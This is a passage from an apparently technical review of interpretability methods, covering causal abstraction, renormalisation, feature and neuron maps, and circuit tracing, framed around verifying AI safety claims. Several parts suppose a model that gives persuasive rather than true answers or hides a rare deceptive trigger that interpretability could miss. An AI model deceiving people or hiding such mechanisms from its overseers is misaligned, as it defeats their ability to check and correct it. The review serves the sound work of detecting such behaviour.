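- For each layer and each possible output, some choice of activations in that layer leads to that output.
- The network has room for the algorithm. Each of the algorithm's variables can have a neuron of its own, in the right order, and every layer has at least one neuron to spare.
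- The network gives the correct answer on every input.

The result covers interventions that insert values the network could produce from some input, including values that result from earlier interventions. Researchers normally use this kind of intervention.

The proof works because the mapping itself can compute the algorithm. Every layer contains full information about the input, so a complicated enough function can compute the algorithm's variables from it, give each one its own coordinate, and keep the remaining information in a spare coordinate. When a researcher changes one of the variables, the function has to translate the new combination back into activations. Some activations in that layer lead to the answer the algorithm would give, so the function can map to those. The network then appears to follow the algorithm, although its own steps may be completely different.

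This is a serious problem for safety claims. Suppose a model answers every question in a test truthfully. One algorithm that would produce these answers works out what is true and reports it. Another works out what the reader will find convincing, which happens to be the truth for every question in the test. If the five assumptions hold for those questions, both algorithms match the model perfectly, and the test can't show which explains the model's answers.

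However, the theorem establishes only that a suitable mapping exists, not that it can be found in practice. On the task with two pairs of objects, Sutter and colleagues found that rotations matched the expected algorithm less well in the network's third layer, whereas more complicated mappings matched it well in every layer. The difference between layers, which had seemed to show where the network kept its intermediate results, therefore depended on the choice of mapping. With complicated mappings, they also matched an algorithm to language models too small to do the task, and to untrained ones. But the match with another algorithm, which copies the first object before doing anything else, stayed at about 50% with every type of mapping they tried. They suspected that even their most complicated mapping was not powerful enough.

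Méloux and colleagues found many competing explanations without using elaborate mappings. They trained networks small enough to search exhaustively for explanations, using logic functions such as XOR, which is 1 when exactly one of its two inputs is 1. A network can compute XOR in several ways. For example, it could check whether at least one input is 1 and whether both are, or it could check separately for "the first but not the second" and "the second but not the first".

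Researchers tested two algorithms for XOR on a network with two hidden layers of three neurons each. They found 159 ways of placing the algorithms in the network with perfect interchange intervention accuracy, including placements of both algorithms. They also searched in the opposite direction and found 85 circuits that still computed XOR when the rest of the network was removed. On average, each circuit's neurons could be interpreted as logic gates in about 536 consistent ways. This gives 45,543 explanations, most of them incompatible with one another because they involve different algorithms or put the same algorithm in different places.

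The number of explanations grew quickly with network size. As the hidden layers went from two neurons to five, the median rose from 8 to 3,700 when the researchers started with algorithms, and from 38 to 910,000 when they started with circuits. Fewer than 2% of the networks had exactly one perfect placement, and none had exactly one interpreted circuit. Training a network on several functions at once reduced the number of explanations, but the effect levelled off after four functions.

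These counts come from tiny networks, so they don't prove that every large network has the same problem. The researchers also tried a larger network, which told handwritten zeros from ones, but could search only its last few layers, where they found 3,209 working circuits. The full network must therefore have either no working circuits or at least 3,209.

### Which mappings should count

The simplest response is to allow only linear mappings, such as rotations. Sutter and colleagues note that their result doesn't apply under this restriction. They also found that as a language model with 410 million parameters learned the task, linear mappings matched the algorithm to it more closely, as one would expect if the mappings were detecting something real in the model. But they couldn't justify this interpretation formally, and linear mappings sometimes scored higher than the model itself did on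 the task, which suggests that linear mappings can also perform part of the task themselves.

The restriction also assumes that networks store information linearly, but whether they do is part of what researchers want to find out. Some small recurrent networks, which read a sequence one item at a time, store a list of symbols non-linearly, by giving each position a different order of magnitude. Geiger, Harding and Icard knew of no causal variable with a non-linear representation in a large pretrained language model, though some features in these models need more than one dimension.

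*Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks* (2026) restricts linear mappings further, to those that never lengthen a vector, so that a mapping can't amplify a faint trace of a variable into a strong signal. But limiting how researchers redescribe a layer wouldn't remove most of the explanations that Méloux and colleagues counted, because those used the network's own neurons without any rotation.

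Choosing the simplest explanation didn't single one out in those experiments either. Méloux and colleagues doubt that one extra neuron is reason enough to reject an entirely different algorithm. They suggest requiring an explanation to account for all of the network's states and give a causal reason for leaving out any component, or judging it by several criteria. Another option is to accept that more than one explanation can be adequate. Physicists, for example, use two formulations of classical mechanics that posit different underlying quantities but make the same predictions.

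Geiger, Harding and Icard reply to Sutter and colleagues by separating implementation from explanation. They compare the new theorem to decades-old arguments by the philosophers Hilary Putnam and John Searle that almost any physical object implements almost any program if "implements" is defined loosely enough. They are willing to accept that a network implements every algorithm that some mapping can match to it, because the mapping would in principle let someone control the network in the algorithm's terms. But they deny that every such algorithm is a good explanation, because a good explanation should also predict what the network will do in new situations.

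Their example is a child who can tell whether two shapes match and whether two faces have the same expression, and can compare the answers. If the child uses the algorithm of checking each pair and then comparing, the child should also be able to do this with arrows that point up or down. If the child can't, the algorithm was the wrong explanation, even if it fitted the original test. Sutter and colleagues had a similar result with language models, where a learned mapping had low accuracy on sentences with names that hadn't appeared in its training data.

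Researchers can test this standard without first settling how networks store information. It would also help tell the truthful algorithm from the persuasive one, since their predictions differ when the truth is unconvincing. But someone has to think of a suitable new situation to test, and safety claims are supposed to cover situations nobody has thought of. Geiger, Harding and Icard don't propose a single class of acceptable mappings, and expect the right restrictions to vary with the system and the task.

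Khanzadeh, Platnick and colleagues (2026), in *Certifying Interventional Agreement Among Observationally Equivalent Causal Models*, narrow down a set of candidate explanations without trying to find a unique one. They start with every candidate that fits the observations and look for an intervention on which two candidates make different predictions. They carry out that intervention on the real system and discard the candidates that predicted the result incorrectly. They repeat this until no permitted intervention below a chosen cost can separate the remaining candidates. If the true explanation was among the original candidates, all the remaining ones are guaranteed to agree with the real system on every permitted intervention below that cost.

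They tested this on networks that read coloured, handwritten digits. In the original images, ink colour and digit shape gave the same answer, so a network could use either. Networks trained on 60,000 examples made no errors on new images of the same kind. But when the researchers edited single digits, the networks' answers differed from those based on shape 26% of the time. More images of the original kind could not have revealed this, because colour and shape give the same answer in all of them. The new method needed an average of 13.6 edits per image to certify how a network read it.

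The guarantee holds only if the list of candidate explanations includes the true one. In some networks, information bypassed a unit that every candidate relied on, so certificates covering interventions on that unit could be wrong with no sign of the error. Twenty additional random interventions exposed 69% of the invalid certificates. Nobody knows how to ensure that a list of candidates for a language model includes the true explanation.

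### Renormalisation

Causal abstraction tests a description that someone has already proposed. Renormalisation is a family of methods from physics for deriving a large-scale description from a small-scale one, and for working out how much the discarded details matter.

A row of tiny magnets gives a simple example. Each magnet points up or down, and each has a 90% chance of pointing the same way as the one before it. The coarse-graining step removes every second magnet. Two successive remaining magnets point the same way if the removed magnet between them matched both or neither, so the chance is 0.9² + 0.1² = 0.82. The rescaling step then treats the remaining magnets as direct neighbours. The result is a row of the same kind, with 82% in place of 90%.

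Repeating the procedure gives about 70%, then 58%, then 51%. If *t* is the chance of matching minus the chance of not matching, each step squares *t*. It starts at 0.8 and soon approaches zero, so distant magnets behave almost independently. Physicists call a quantity irrelevant if it shrinks under repeated coarse-graining, and relevant if it grows. Materials with very different details can share the same relevant quantities and so behave alike on a large scale, which physicists call universality.

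On a two-dimensional grid, removing magnets in this way gives an exact description of the rest, but it adds direct interactions between distant magnets. Physicists can drop these interactions to simplify the description, but it is then no longer exact. A good scheme has to choose which details to remove so that these interactions don't arise.

*Towards Worst-Case Guarantees with Scale-Aware Interpretability* (Greenspan, Berman and colleagues, 2026) proposes developing similar schemes for neural networks. A scheme would start with a set of features, a measure of scale, and a behaviour that researchers want to predict within a certain error. It would return a smaller set of features, ranked by how much they matter for that behaviour, and a limit on the influence of everything it discarded.

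That limit is the most important part for safety. Greenspan and colleagues call the property they are looking for separation of scales. In a simple form, it means that for every state h and every change δ that affects only the discarded details,

|X(h + δ) − X(h)| ≤ ε

where X is the behaviour of interest and ε is the largest acceptable error. In the first two-neuron example, the discarded detail is how the total is divided between the neurons. If X is the total after one step, ε can be zero, because the division makes no difference. After the change of weight, a total of 10 can lead to anything from 6 to 8, so ε has to be 2.

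If researchers could prove such a limit for a large model, with X as a measure of deception, they would have much of what they need to support a claim like "the model never lies". Any hidden trigger would either act through the features they had kept, where they could look for it, or have too little effect on X to matter.

Nobody has derived a guarantee of this kind for a large language model. Physicists have proved separation of scales for various idealised physical systems, and in others they have evidence for it from scaling laws. Exact results also exist for neural networks in the limit of infinite width. In that limit, with suitable scaling, functions called kernels fully determine a network's behaviour. A kernel measures how similarly the network treats two inputs. Ranking a kernel's components by size is one possible way to choose which features to keep, but real networks have finite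 width and can learn new features in ways this limit leaves out.

The rest of the proposal is a research programme, and its most basic open problem is how to define "scale" in a network, which has no obvious equivalent of distance. Greenspan and colleagues regard diffusion models, which generate images by removing noise in stages, as one of the clearest cases. The noise level serves as the scale, because heavy noise hides textures and edges but leaves the overall composition. Language models have several possible scales, such as the length of text over which a topic or a speaker stays the same. The size of a sparse autoencoder's dictionary also acts somewhat like a scale, since features split as it grows, but it may not correspond to any division in the network.

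Greenspan and colleagues propose building a toy model of renormalisation, in which researchers would train networks on artificial data with a known hierarchy and see how the networks represent it. They also propose a general tool that would extract features from real models at several scales, whereas sparse autoencoders now extract them at one. They leave both to future work, and acknowledge that the methods may require too much computation for the largest models or that the guarantees may weaken outside idealised cases.

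They also distinguish a strict limit, which would hold for every discarded component, from a probabilistic one, which they consider more achievable. The difference matters for rare mechanisms, because a limit that holds with a probability of 99.9999% could still allow a trigger that appears in one input in 10 million. A related problem in physics is the dangerously irrelevant quantity, which shrinks with every step of coarse-graining but changes the large-scale behaviour if it is set to zero. To avoid this, Greenspan and colleagues stress the choice of behaviours to measure. Researchers would therefore need some idea of what a dangerous mechanism might do before they could be confident that a scheme hadn't discarded it.

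## Maps of structure in weights, neurons and features

Coarse-graining a network means merging some of its parts. Researchers cannot predict from theory which parts of a given network belong together, so they have tried to map trained networks directly. Some maps group neurons that detect similar things, some group strongly connected neurons, and some group features that activate on the same text.

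### Families, bands and branches in vision models

The earliest maps were of InceptionV1. In *Naturally Occurring Equivariance in Neural Networks* (2020), Olah, Cammarata and colleagues described families of neurons that detect versions of the same pattern. One layer has ten curve detectors, each responding to curves facing a particular direction, and together they cover all orientations. When the researchers rotated an image of a curve, activity moved from one member of the family to the next. Members of another family detect a colour against a contrasting background and differ only in hue.

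The connections between families are just as regular. Curve detectors in earlier layers excite a later one if they detect curves at a similar angle, and inhibit it if they detect curves facing the other way. The weight between two detectors therefore depends mainly on the difference between their angles. If ten evenly spaced detectors connect to ten more, the 100 connections involve only ten possible differences in angle, so ten numbers can describe them all. In *Curve Circuits* (2021), Cammarata and colleagues tested their understanding of this pattern by writing a set of weights by hand. The handmade detectors responded to curves much as the originals did.

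Weight banding is a pattern in a whole layer. A neuron in a vision network has a small grid of weights for each neuron it reads from, with one weight for each position in an image patch. Petrov, Voss and colleagues (2021), in *Weight Banding*, compressed these grids into a few colours to view a whole layer at once. They saw horizontal stripes in the last layer with such grids in InceptionV1 and several other networks. These networks then pool each neuron's activity over the image, which discards most information about position. The researchers suspected that the stripes preserve some information about height, since sky is usually above ground. To test this, they trained smaller networks. The stripes became vertical when they turned the training images on their sides, and disappeared when they removed the pooling step.

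Branch specialisation is closer to what people mean by an organ. Voss and colleagues found all 30 curve-related features in one branch of InceptionV1. If training had distributed neurons over the branches at random, the chance of all 30 ending up in that branch would be less than one in 10²². AlexNet, an image classifier from 2012, has a similar division. Its designers split it in two because it didn't fit on one graphics processor, and in every training run, one half of its first layer came to detect mostly colours and the other mostly black-and-white edges.

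Engineers had built the compartments into both networks, and training determined only what each one contained. Voss and colleagues therefore ran a small experiment on the first two layers of InceptionV1, which have no branches. They tabulated the connection strength between each neuron in one layer and each neuron in the next, ignoring sign. They then used singular value decomposition, which finds the few patterns that account for most of the variation in a table, and positioned each neuron by its scores on the main patterns. Neurons with similar functions ended up close together, along axes that seemed to correspond to colour and fineness of detail.

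Olah thought this was, if anything, better than the result with branches, because it arranges neurons along several axes instead of sorting them into compartments. The method should work in any network where related features connect more strongly to one another than to unrelated ones. But the experiment covered only two early layers, where neurons are easiest to interpret. The sorting into branches breaks down in InceptionV1's later layers, which Olah attributed to superposition.

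### Looking for modules by graph clustering

Filan, Casper and colleagues (2021), in *Clusterability in Neural Networks*, looked for modules without interpreting any neurons. They treated a network as a graph in which each neuron is a point and each weight is a link, with a strength equal to the weight's absolute value. A module is then a group of neurons with strong links inside the group and weak links to the rest of the network. To measure how well a network divides into groups X₁ to X_k, they used the normalised cut:

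n-cut = Σᵢ cut(Xᵢ) / vol(Xᵢ)

Here cut(Xᵢ) is the total strength of the links between group Xᵢ and the rest of the network, and vol(Xᵢ) is the total strength of each neuron's links, summed over the neurons in the group. Each term is the share of a group's connections that lead outside it, so a low score means a good division.

Suppose neurons A and B are in one layer, and C and D are in the next. The links from A to C and from B to D have strength 0.9, and the links from A to D and from B to C have strength 0.1. Each neuron's link strengths add up to 1, so any pair of neurons has a volume of 2.

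- Dividing the neurons into {A, C} and {B, D} cuts the two weak links, for a total of 0.2. The normalised cut is 0.2/2 + 0.2/2 = 0.2.
- Dividing them into {A, D} and {B, C} cuts the two strong links, for a total of 1.8. The normalised cut is 1.8/2 + 1.8/2 = 1.8.

Dividing by volume prevents the method from splitting off single neurons just because they are weakly connected. Separating a fifth neuron with a single link of strength 0.05 would cut very little total weight, but the neuron's only link would then lead outside its group, so the normalised cut would be above 1.

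A large network has too many possible divisions to check them all, so Filan and colleagues used spectral clustering, an approximate method for finding a good division, to split each network into 12 groups. They found that trained networks usually divide more cleanly than networks with random initial weights. But training also changes the mix of weights, for instance by making a few large, and this alone can lower the score. They therefore compared each trained network with versions that had the same weights in shuffled positions. The trained networks often scored better than these too, though less consistently.

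Strong links inside a group don't prove that its neurons do a job together. The graph isn't unique either, because in a network whose neurons pass on only positive sums, doubling a neuron's incoming weights and halving its outgoing ones changes the strengths of the links but not what the network computes. In *Quantifying Local Specialization in Deep Neural Networks*, Hod, Casper and colleagues (2021) tested whether clusters have functions by removing them one at a time and comparing the damage with that from removing random groups. They also checked whether neurons in the same cluster respond to similar inputs. Both tests gave evidence of specialisation, even for clusters based only on weights.

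Csordás, van Steenkiste and Schmidhuber (2021), in *Are Neural Nets Modular?*, started from the functions instead. They chose a subtask and trained a mask to switch off every weight the network didn't need for it. The networks often used different weights for different subtasks, but they also failed to reuse weights where an engineer would have. A network that had to add two separate pairs of numbers learned addition twice. If this is typical, a language model might have several modules that perform the same deceptive function in different situations, and finding one would not lead researchers to the others.

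### The arrangement of features in language models

Most researchers thought that neurons in language models were too mixed to map, so they mapped the features found by sparse autoencoders. *The Geometry of Concepts* (Li, Michaud and colleagues, 2024) studied the feature dictionaries of Gemma 2 2B, a small Google model, at three scales.

At the smallest scale, the researchers looked for parallelograms. If the step from "Austria" to "Vienna" is the same as the step from "Switzerland" to "Bern", the four points form a parallelogram, and the step represents the relation between a country and its capital. The parallelograms were poor at first because irrelevant properties, such as word length, also affected the positions. They became much clearer when the researchers removed the directions associated with those properties.

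At the middle scale, they looked for groups of features that are active on the same passages. They split text into blocks of 256 tokens and recorded which features were active in each block. One of their measures of how far two features go together was the phi coefficient:

φ = (n₁₁n₀₀ − n₁₀n₀₁) / √((n₁₁ + n₁₀)(n₀₁ + n₀₀)(n₁₁ + n₀₁)(n₁₀ + n₀₀))

Here n₁₁ is the number of blocks in which both features are active, n₀₀ the number in which neither is, and n₁₀ and n₀₁ the numbers in which only one is. Suppose two features are each active in 100 of 1,000 blocks. If they were unrelated, they would be active together in about 10 blocks, and φ would be about 0. If they are active together in 50 blocks, φ is about 0.44.

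Li and colleagues clustered features by these scores, without using the features' directions. They found that features in the same cluster also pointed in similar directions, far more than chance would explain. Features for code and mathematics, for example, formed a separate region, which the researchers compared to a lobe of the brain.

At the largest scale, they found that the variance of the whole cloud of features fell from one axis to the next roughly according to a power law, most steeply in the middle layers. If the feature directions were spread evenly, the cloud would be about equally wide along every axis. This result describes the whole dictionary, but nobody has used it to predict anything the model does.

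The lobes are easier to interpret, but features that are active together don't necessarily work together. A feature for Python keywords and one for error messages could both be active on programming forums without either affecting the other. Conversely, InceptionV1's mirrored detectors for left-facing and right-facing dog heads belong to a single circuit but are seldom strongly active at once. Co-firing is good evidence that features occur in the same kind of text, but researchers have to ablate one feature and measure the effect on the other to learn whether they depend on each other.

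Maps can also show structure that training did not create. In *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability*, Méloux, Dirupo and colleagues (2025) describe a growing number of cases in which probes, sparse autoencoders and even causal tests gave plausible explanations of networks with random weights. The title refers to a 2009 brain-scanning study in which standard analyses found signs of social emotion in a dead salmon. Méloux and colleagues recommend treating each explanation as a statistical estimate and testing it against specific alternatives. For a map of lobes, one alternative that Li and colleagues' chance baseline doesn't rule out is that topics are clustered in the text itself, and that even an untrained network would preserve some of this clustering.

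A map of features also depends on the size of the dictionary. In *Towards Monosemanticity*, Bricken and colleagues found that a small dictionary had one feature for base64, which encodes data as letters and digits. A larger dictionary had three: one for the letters, one for the digits, and one for base64 that encodes ordinary text. They called this feature splitting. It would be harmless if larger dictionaries only divided broad features into finer ones.

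But the features don't always divide so neatly. In *A is for Absorption*, Chanin and colleagues (2024) found features that seemed to detect words beginning with a certain letter but didn't activate on some of those words. This is a side effect of the penalty that training places on active features. Representing the word "short" with both a "starts with S" feature and a "short" feature incurs a larger penalty than using the "short" feature alone. The autoencoder can reduce the penalty by building the first letter into the direction for "short". The specific feature has then absorbed the general one, which no longer activates on that word.

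In *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis* (2025), Leask, Bussmann and colleagues trained one sparse autoencoder on the dictionary directions of another. It split a feature for Einstein into features for "scientist", "Germany" and "famous person". So the entries of a large dictionary aren't necessarily the smallest parts of a model, and some are combinations of broader features. In 2025, Bussmann, Nabeshima and colleagues introduced Matryoshka autoencoders to keep both the broad and the specific features. Their dictionaries are nested, and each smaller one is trained to reconstruct activations on its own. This preserves general features and reduces absorption. Researchers get descriptions at several levels of detail, but they choose the sizes of the nested dictionaries themselves.

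Some structure in language models does resemble the families in vision models. In *Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear*, Engels, Michaud and colleagues (2024) found that several models arrange the days of the week in a circle, so a single angle describes the whole family, as with the curve detectors. When they moved an activation around the circle, the models' answers to questions such as "What is two days after Monday?" changed accordingly, which showed that the models use the angle.

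### Whether the structure recurs in other models

A map of one model is more useful if other models have the same structure. Olah quotes *Zoom In*, which compares the study of circuits to cell biology and argues that biologists might study only a few important species if every species had cells with completely different parts. If features are universal, researchers could make something like a periodic table of them. Many features recur across vision models, including edge detectors and curve detectors.

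In *Universal Neurons in GPT2 Language Models* (2024), Gurnee and colleagues compared models that differed only in their random starting weights and found that only 1–5% of neurons had a counterpart that was consistently active on the same text. In *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features* (2025), Paulo and Belrose trained autoencoders from different random starts on the same activations of Llama 3 8B. With 131,000 features each, the autoencoders had only about 30% in common. Because the network was the same each time, all of the disagreement came from the autoencoders.

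Large-scale structure might still recur where individual parts don't. In *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (2024), Huh, Cheung and colleagues proposed that as models become more capable, they converge on a shared representation of the world, even if some learn from images and others from text. The researchers tested this with items that both kinds of model could process, such as pictures and their captions. For each item, they listed its ten nearest neighbours in one model and its ten nearest in the other, and counted how many appeared in both lists:

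alignment = average of (neighbours in both lists) / 10

Comparing models by the nearest neighbours they share avoids having to match up neurons or features. Vision models that solved more tasks were more similar to one another, and better language models were more similar to vision models. But the highest alignment between language and vision was about 0.16, meaning that fewer than two in ten neighbours were the same. Chance would give about 0.01 with around 1,000 items, so the similarity is real. Huh and colleagues left open whether the remaining gap is noise or a real difference.

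Jha and colleagues (2025), in *Harnessing the Universal Geometry of Embeddings*, later learned to translate between the vectors of different text models without any examples of the same text encoded by both. This would be very hard if the models arranged texts in unrelated ways. But Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026), in *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, found that common measures of similarity give higher scores to larger networks, even when there is no real similarity to detect. After they corrected for this, most of the apparent convergence in overall geometry disappeared. The models still matched in which items were neighbours, but not in how far apart the items were.

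If this is right, different models represent roughly the same things as similar. That is weaker than sharing modules, variables or algorithms. In *A Mechanistic Explanation for Why You Should Do Automated Interpretabiltiy*, tsogt treats the platonic hypothesis as correct and argues that weaker models can therefore interpret stronger ones. But two models could both represent questions about bank fraud as similar to questions about tax evasion and still differ in whether they answer them honestly.

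### The challenge of 2026

All the work on dictionaries rests on the assumption that neurons are the wrong units. In October 2026, Nick Cammarata, a researcher at the AI company Goodfire, argued in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* that this assumption was a mistake. Cammarata co-wrote *Zoom In* and helped to find the circuit used to introduce the idea of superposition, in which the car feature spreads over several dog neurons. The original interpretation was that the network stored the car feature across these neurons so that later neurons could recover it. He now says that no later neuron reads the combination, and that as far as he knows nobody has published a second circuit in which a feature spreads this way.

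He gives a similar account of a neuron in InceptionV1 that responds to both cats and cars. According to *Media Monitor* (2026), which summarises an article in MIT Technology Review, he found that the neuron detects a V shape common to both. A reader of *superposition is not just neuron polysemanticity* had suggested more generally that a neuron that looks mixed may track a single concept that the researcher doesn't recognise.

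Cammarata also retrained InceptionV1 with architectural improvements developed after 2014. Almost no neurons in the original's last layer were easy to interpret, but 99–100% were in the new version, which had the same size and training data. He then trained further versions over a 300-fold range of sizes. Under superposition, he would have expected neurons in the smallest networks to combine unrelated things. Instead, those neurons were more general. The smallest networks had one neuron for many kinds of car, while larger networks had several neurons for specific kinds.

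*Softmax Linear Units* (2022) had already given some evidence that architecture affects how readable neurons are. It reported that a different activation function raised the share of neurons with a quickly recognisable meaning from 35% to 60%, but it also found signs that the change made some features clearer by hiding others more deeply. Anyone who claims that a new architecture has made a network easier to interpret has to rule this out.

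For language models, Cammarata's main evidence is a preliminary audit of Qwen3-32B, an open model from Alibaba. A transformer's neurons are in its MLP layers. In recent models, a neuron's activation can be negative as well as positive, and Cammarata calls each sign a pole. He estimates that about 90% of poles have one main job, about 7% have two related jobs, and 2–4% are not yet understood. In 2023, by contrast, Bricken and colleagues scored neurons in a one-layer model for interpretability on a scale from 0 to 14, and the median score was 0. That same year, an OpenAI project that Cammarata started found only about 1.7% of neurons interpretable, even by its most generous measure.

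Cammarata thinks most of the remaining mixtures come from what he calls recursive generalization, in which a neuron develops new uses from its earlier ones. One neuron first detected the letters "iy", then came to detect "diy", and finally "do it yourself", which doesn't contain "iy". Someone who saw only the final neuron might conclude that it detected unrelated things.

Cammarata acknowledges that the 90% figure depends on how many weak activations are counted and on what a person regards as one thing. A neuron for the Titanic, for instance, responds weakly to other voyages and to steam engines. An ingenious researcher might also find a story connecting almost any two uses of a neuron. A description is more convincing if it predicts how the neuron will respond to new text.

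His colleagues attempted this in November. Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026), in *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, studied Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, a mixture-of-experts model. Such a model divides many of its neurons into groups called experts, and a router sends each token to only a few of them. The researchers made three main measurements:

- They set the weakest 92.2% of the expert neurons' activations to zero at each step. The model's loss rose by only 2.9%.
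- They traced which earlier neurons activate each neuron and which later ones use its output, and grouped these patterns into modes. Most neurons had one mode, or one that accounted for nearly all of their effect.
- They had AI agents experiment on neurons and write short descriptions of them. Using a description, another model could tell with 95% accuracy whether the neuron would be active in a passage or whether the passage was random text. When the researchers switched a neuron off and replaced it with activations predicted from its description, they recovered 73% of the recoverable damage.

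The 73% is the more informative result, because even a vague description is often enough to distinguish the right topic from random text. It applies to strong activations, which the researchers found to be the most influential and the easiest to describe. They accept that some neurons, such as a Colorado neuron with a rare mode for tornadoes, have several unrelated uses.

Two posts from the Anthropic Fellows Program reached similar conclusions by looking at neurons' outputs. A neuron adds its activation times one fixed vector to the residual stream, so its output always points in the same direction or the opposite one. In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1* (2026), Shone and Dunlap use the Jacobian lens to find the words that each vector makes the model more likely to say. One neuron in Llama 3.1 8B is active for two unrelated subjects, the password-cracking program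 John the Ripper and the author of the fourth Gospel, and in both cases it makes the model more likely to say "John".

In the cases Shone and Dunlap sampled, neurons contributed two unrelated concepts at once about 1% of the time or less. By moving outputs to other layers, they also found that a neuron's vector has roughly the same meaning across most of the network. They usually had to change many neurons to make a model get a fact wrong, but most of those neurons represented something related to the fact. In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2* (2026), Shone and Dunlap tested whether neurons are useful as tools. Neurons steered models about as well as trained methods did, and detected harmful text better than keyword searches but usually less well than classifiers trained on labelled examples.

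Other researchers disagree about how much this changes. *Media Monitor* reports that Chris Potts of Stanford thinks Cammarata's essay is little more than a hunch. Jacob Hilton of the Alignment Research Center estimated that people understand less than 0.01% of how a top model works, and Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind found the work interesting but didn't think it changed the overall picture significantly. In an earlier study of vision models, *Choosing the right basis for interpretability* (Colin, Goetschalckx and colleagues, 2024), participants judged images associated with neurons and with dictionary features. They found the dictionary features easier to interpret, especially in the deepest layers. Since Cammarata blames the architecture for the confusion in InceptionV1's deep layers, a fair test would repeat this comparison on his retrained networks.

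### What clean neurons would mean for larger structure

If neurons are good units, mapping becomes simpler. The number of neurons is fixed, so a map of them wouldn't change with the size of a dictionary or the random start of an autoencoder. Researchers could also use the network's own weights instead of the approximate connections between learned features. Olah's explanation for why large-scale structure is hard to see is superposition, in which networks pack unrelated features together. That explanation would mostly not apply, so the organisation he hoped to uncover by undoing superposition should already be visible among the neurons.

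There would still be far too many neurons to read. *LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (inneratom-ai, 2026) measured how many neurons each of 23 open models needs on a token to keep its loss from rising by more than 2.9%. In the four families that don't use mixture-of-experts, larger models needed a smaller share of their neurons but more neurons in total.

| Family | Model sizes (parameters) | Neurons needed per token | Increase |
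|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 | 270 million to 27 billion | 14,000 to 286,000 | 20.5-fold |
| Qwen3 | 0.6 to 14 billion | 31,000 to 187,000 | 6.1-fold |
| OLMo | 1 to 7 billion | 45,000 to 105,000 | 2.3-fold |
| Granite | 2 to 8 billion | 121,000 to 170,000 | 1.4-fold |

In the largest Gemma 3 model, this comes to about 4,600 neurons in each of its 62 layers. That is far more than the roughly 300 dictionary features active at a time in Claude 3 Sonnet, although the two counts aren't strictly comparable. At one minute per neuron, reading the 286,000 neurons behind a single token would take more than two years of full-time work. Clean neurons would give researchers better parts to group, but they wouldn't reduce the need for grouping.

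The same study raised a question about Goodfire's measurements. Tigges and colleagues had left alone the shared expert, a group of neurons that processes every token. When inneratom-ai included it, the model kept about 18% of its active neurons under Goodfire's rule, rather than 7.8%. In two other mixture-of-experts models, much of the neurons' apparent selectivity came from the router, which sorts the tokens before the neurons receive them. If this were true more generally, part of the structure would come from the division into experts, as it did with InceptionV1's branches. However, inneratom-ai has not yet run this check on the model Goodfire studied, and thinks the result there may differ.

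Superposition could also remain in the residual stream. Linsefors (2026), in *I don't expect superposition in transformer MLP neurons*, expects to find it there but not in the neurons, partly because the residual stream needs much more compression and partly because superposition everywhere would cause too much interference. The largest Gemma 3 model has about 1.3 million neurons, which all write to a vector of only 5,376 numbers, so their output directions can't all be at right angles to one another.

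This is a problem for finding modules by clustering neurons. The strength of the connection between two neurons in different layers depends on how closely the vector one writes lines up with the vector the other reads. In 5,376 dimensions, two random directions line up by about 0.01 on average, where 1 is a perfect match. If a neuron has 20 real connections with a strength of 0.5 and a million accidental ones with a strength of 0.01, the real connections add up to 10 and the accidental ones to 10,000, so a normalised cut would measure almost entirely noise. The accidental connections are the interference weights that Olah listed among his five hurdles, and they would remain even if every neuron had a single, obvious meaning.

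Researchers can avoid most of this noise by keeping only the connections that matter on real text, as Tigges and colleagues did when they traced modes. But the resulting map depends on the text. In *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability*, testingthewaters (2026) asks which documents Goodfire's results are based on, and would like to see the methods tried on gibberish, on patterns that a model has to learn from the prompt, and on attempts to break its safety training. The same caution applies to Tigges and colleagues' finding that removing 92.2% of activations raised loss by only 2.9%. That figure is an average, and if a rare trigger depended on weak activations, removing them would barely change the average.

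Cammarata says it is still an open question how much combinations of neurons matter. Shone and Dunlap found that facts seem to depend on many neurons at once, and a trait such as honesty could be spread over far more. In that case, a map with a correct label on every neuron would show where the pieces are, but researchers would still have to find out how they work together on a particular input.

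## Traced computations: how far circuit analysis reaches upward

Researchers can study how a model's parts work together on a particular input by tracing one word of its output back to the features that produced it. In March 2025, Anthropic published a method for doing this and applied it to Claude 3.5 Haiku, a commercial model from October 2024. Each trace produces an attribution graph, a diagram of which features influenced one another and the output on one prompt. The graph is built from individual features, but researchers have to group them into larger units to make sense of it.

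### Building an attribution graph

Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025), in *Circuit Tracing*, start by training a substitute for the model's MLP layers, which contain its neurons. The substitute is a cross-layer transcoder. Like a sparse autoencoder, it has a large dictionary of features. But an autoencoder reconstructs a set of activations, whereas a transcoder predicts a layer's output from its input, so its features stand for steps in the computation. Each feature reads from the residual stream at one layer and can contribute to the output of that layer and every later one. For the third layer, the prediction is

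**ŷ**₃ = W₁₃**a**₁ + W₂₃**a**₂ + W₃₃**a**₃

Here **a**₁ lists the strengths of the first layer's features, nearly all of which are zero, and W₁₃ contains the vectors that those features add to the third layer's output. The largest transcoder for Claude 3.5 Haiku had 30 million features, of which about 235 were active on each token.

Replacing the neurons with the transcoder gives a "replacement model", which is easier to interpret but only a rough copy of the original. For an 18-layer research model, the best replacement chose the same next token as the original on 50% of test prompts. The researchers therefore build a closer copy for each prompt they study. They add the transcoder's errors back in as "error nodes" and fix the attention patterns at their original values. These patterns determine how much information each token takes from earlier ones. The closer copy gives exactly the original's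 output on that prompt, but it may reach that output in a different way, and nobody can interpret the error nodes.

Fixing the attention patterns (and some scaling factors) also makes it simple to calculate how much a source feature s affects a target feature t:

influence of s on t = a_s × w_st

Here a_s is the strength of the source feature on this prompt, and w_st is the total weight of the direct paths between the two. The influences on a feature add up to its input, and the feature becomes active if this input is above a threshold. If a Texas feature received 3 from a Dallas feature, 1 from a feature for "state" and −0.5 from an error node, its input would be 3.5.

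Even a short prompt can produce millions of these connections. An algorithm prunes the graph by removing nodes and connections that have little direct or indirect influence on the output. This typically leaves a tenth of the nodes, and the graph then explains about 20% less of the behaviour. The pruned graph can still have hundreds of nodes and tens of thousands of connections. Finally, researchers label the features and group those with similar roles into "supernodes".

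### From Dallas to Austin

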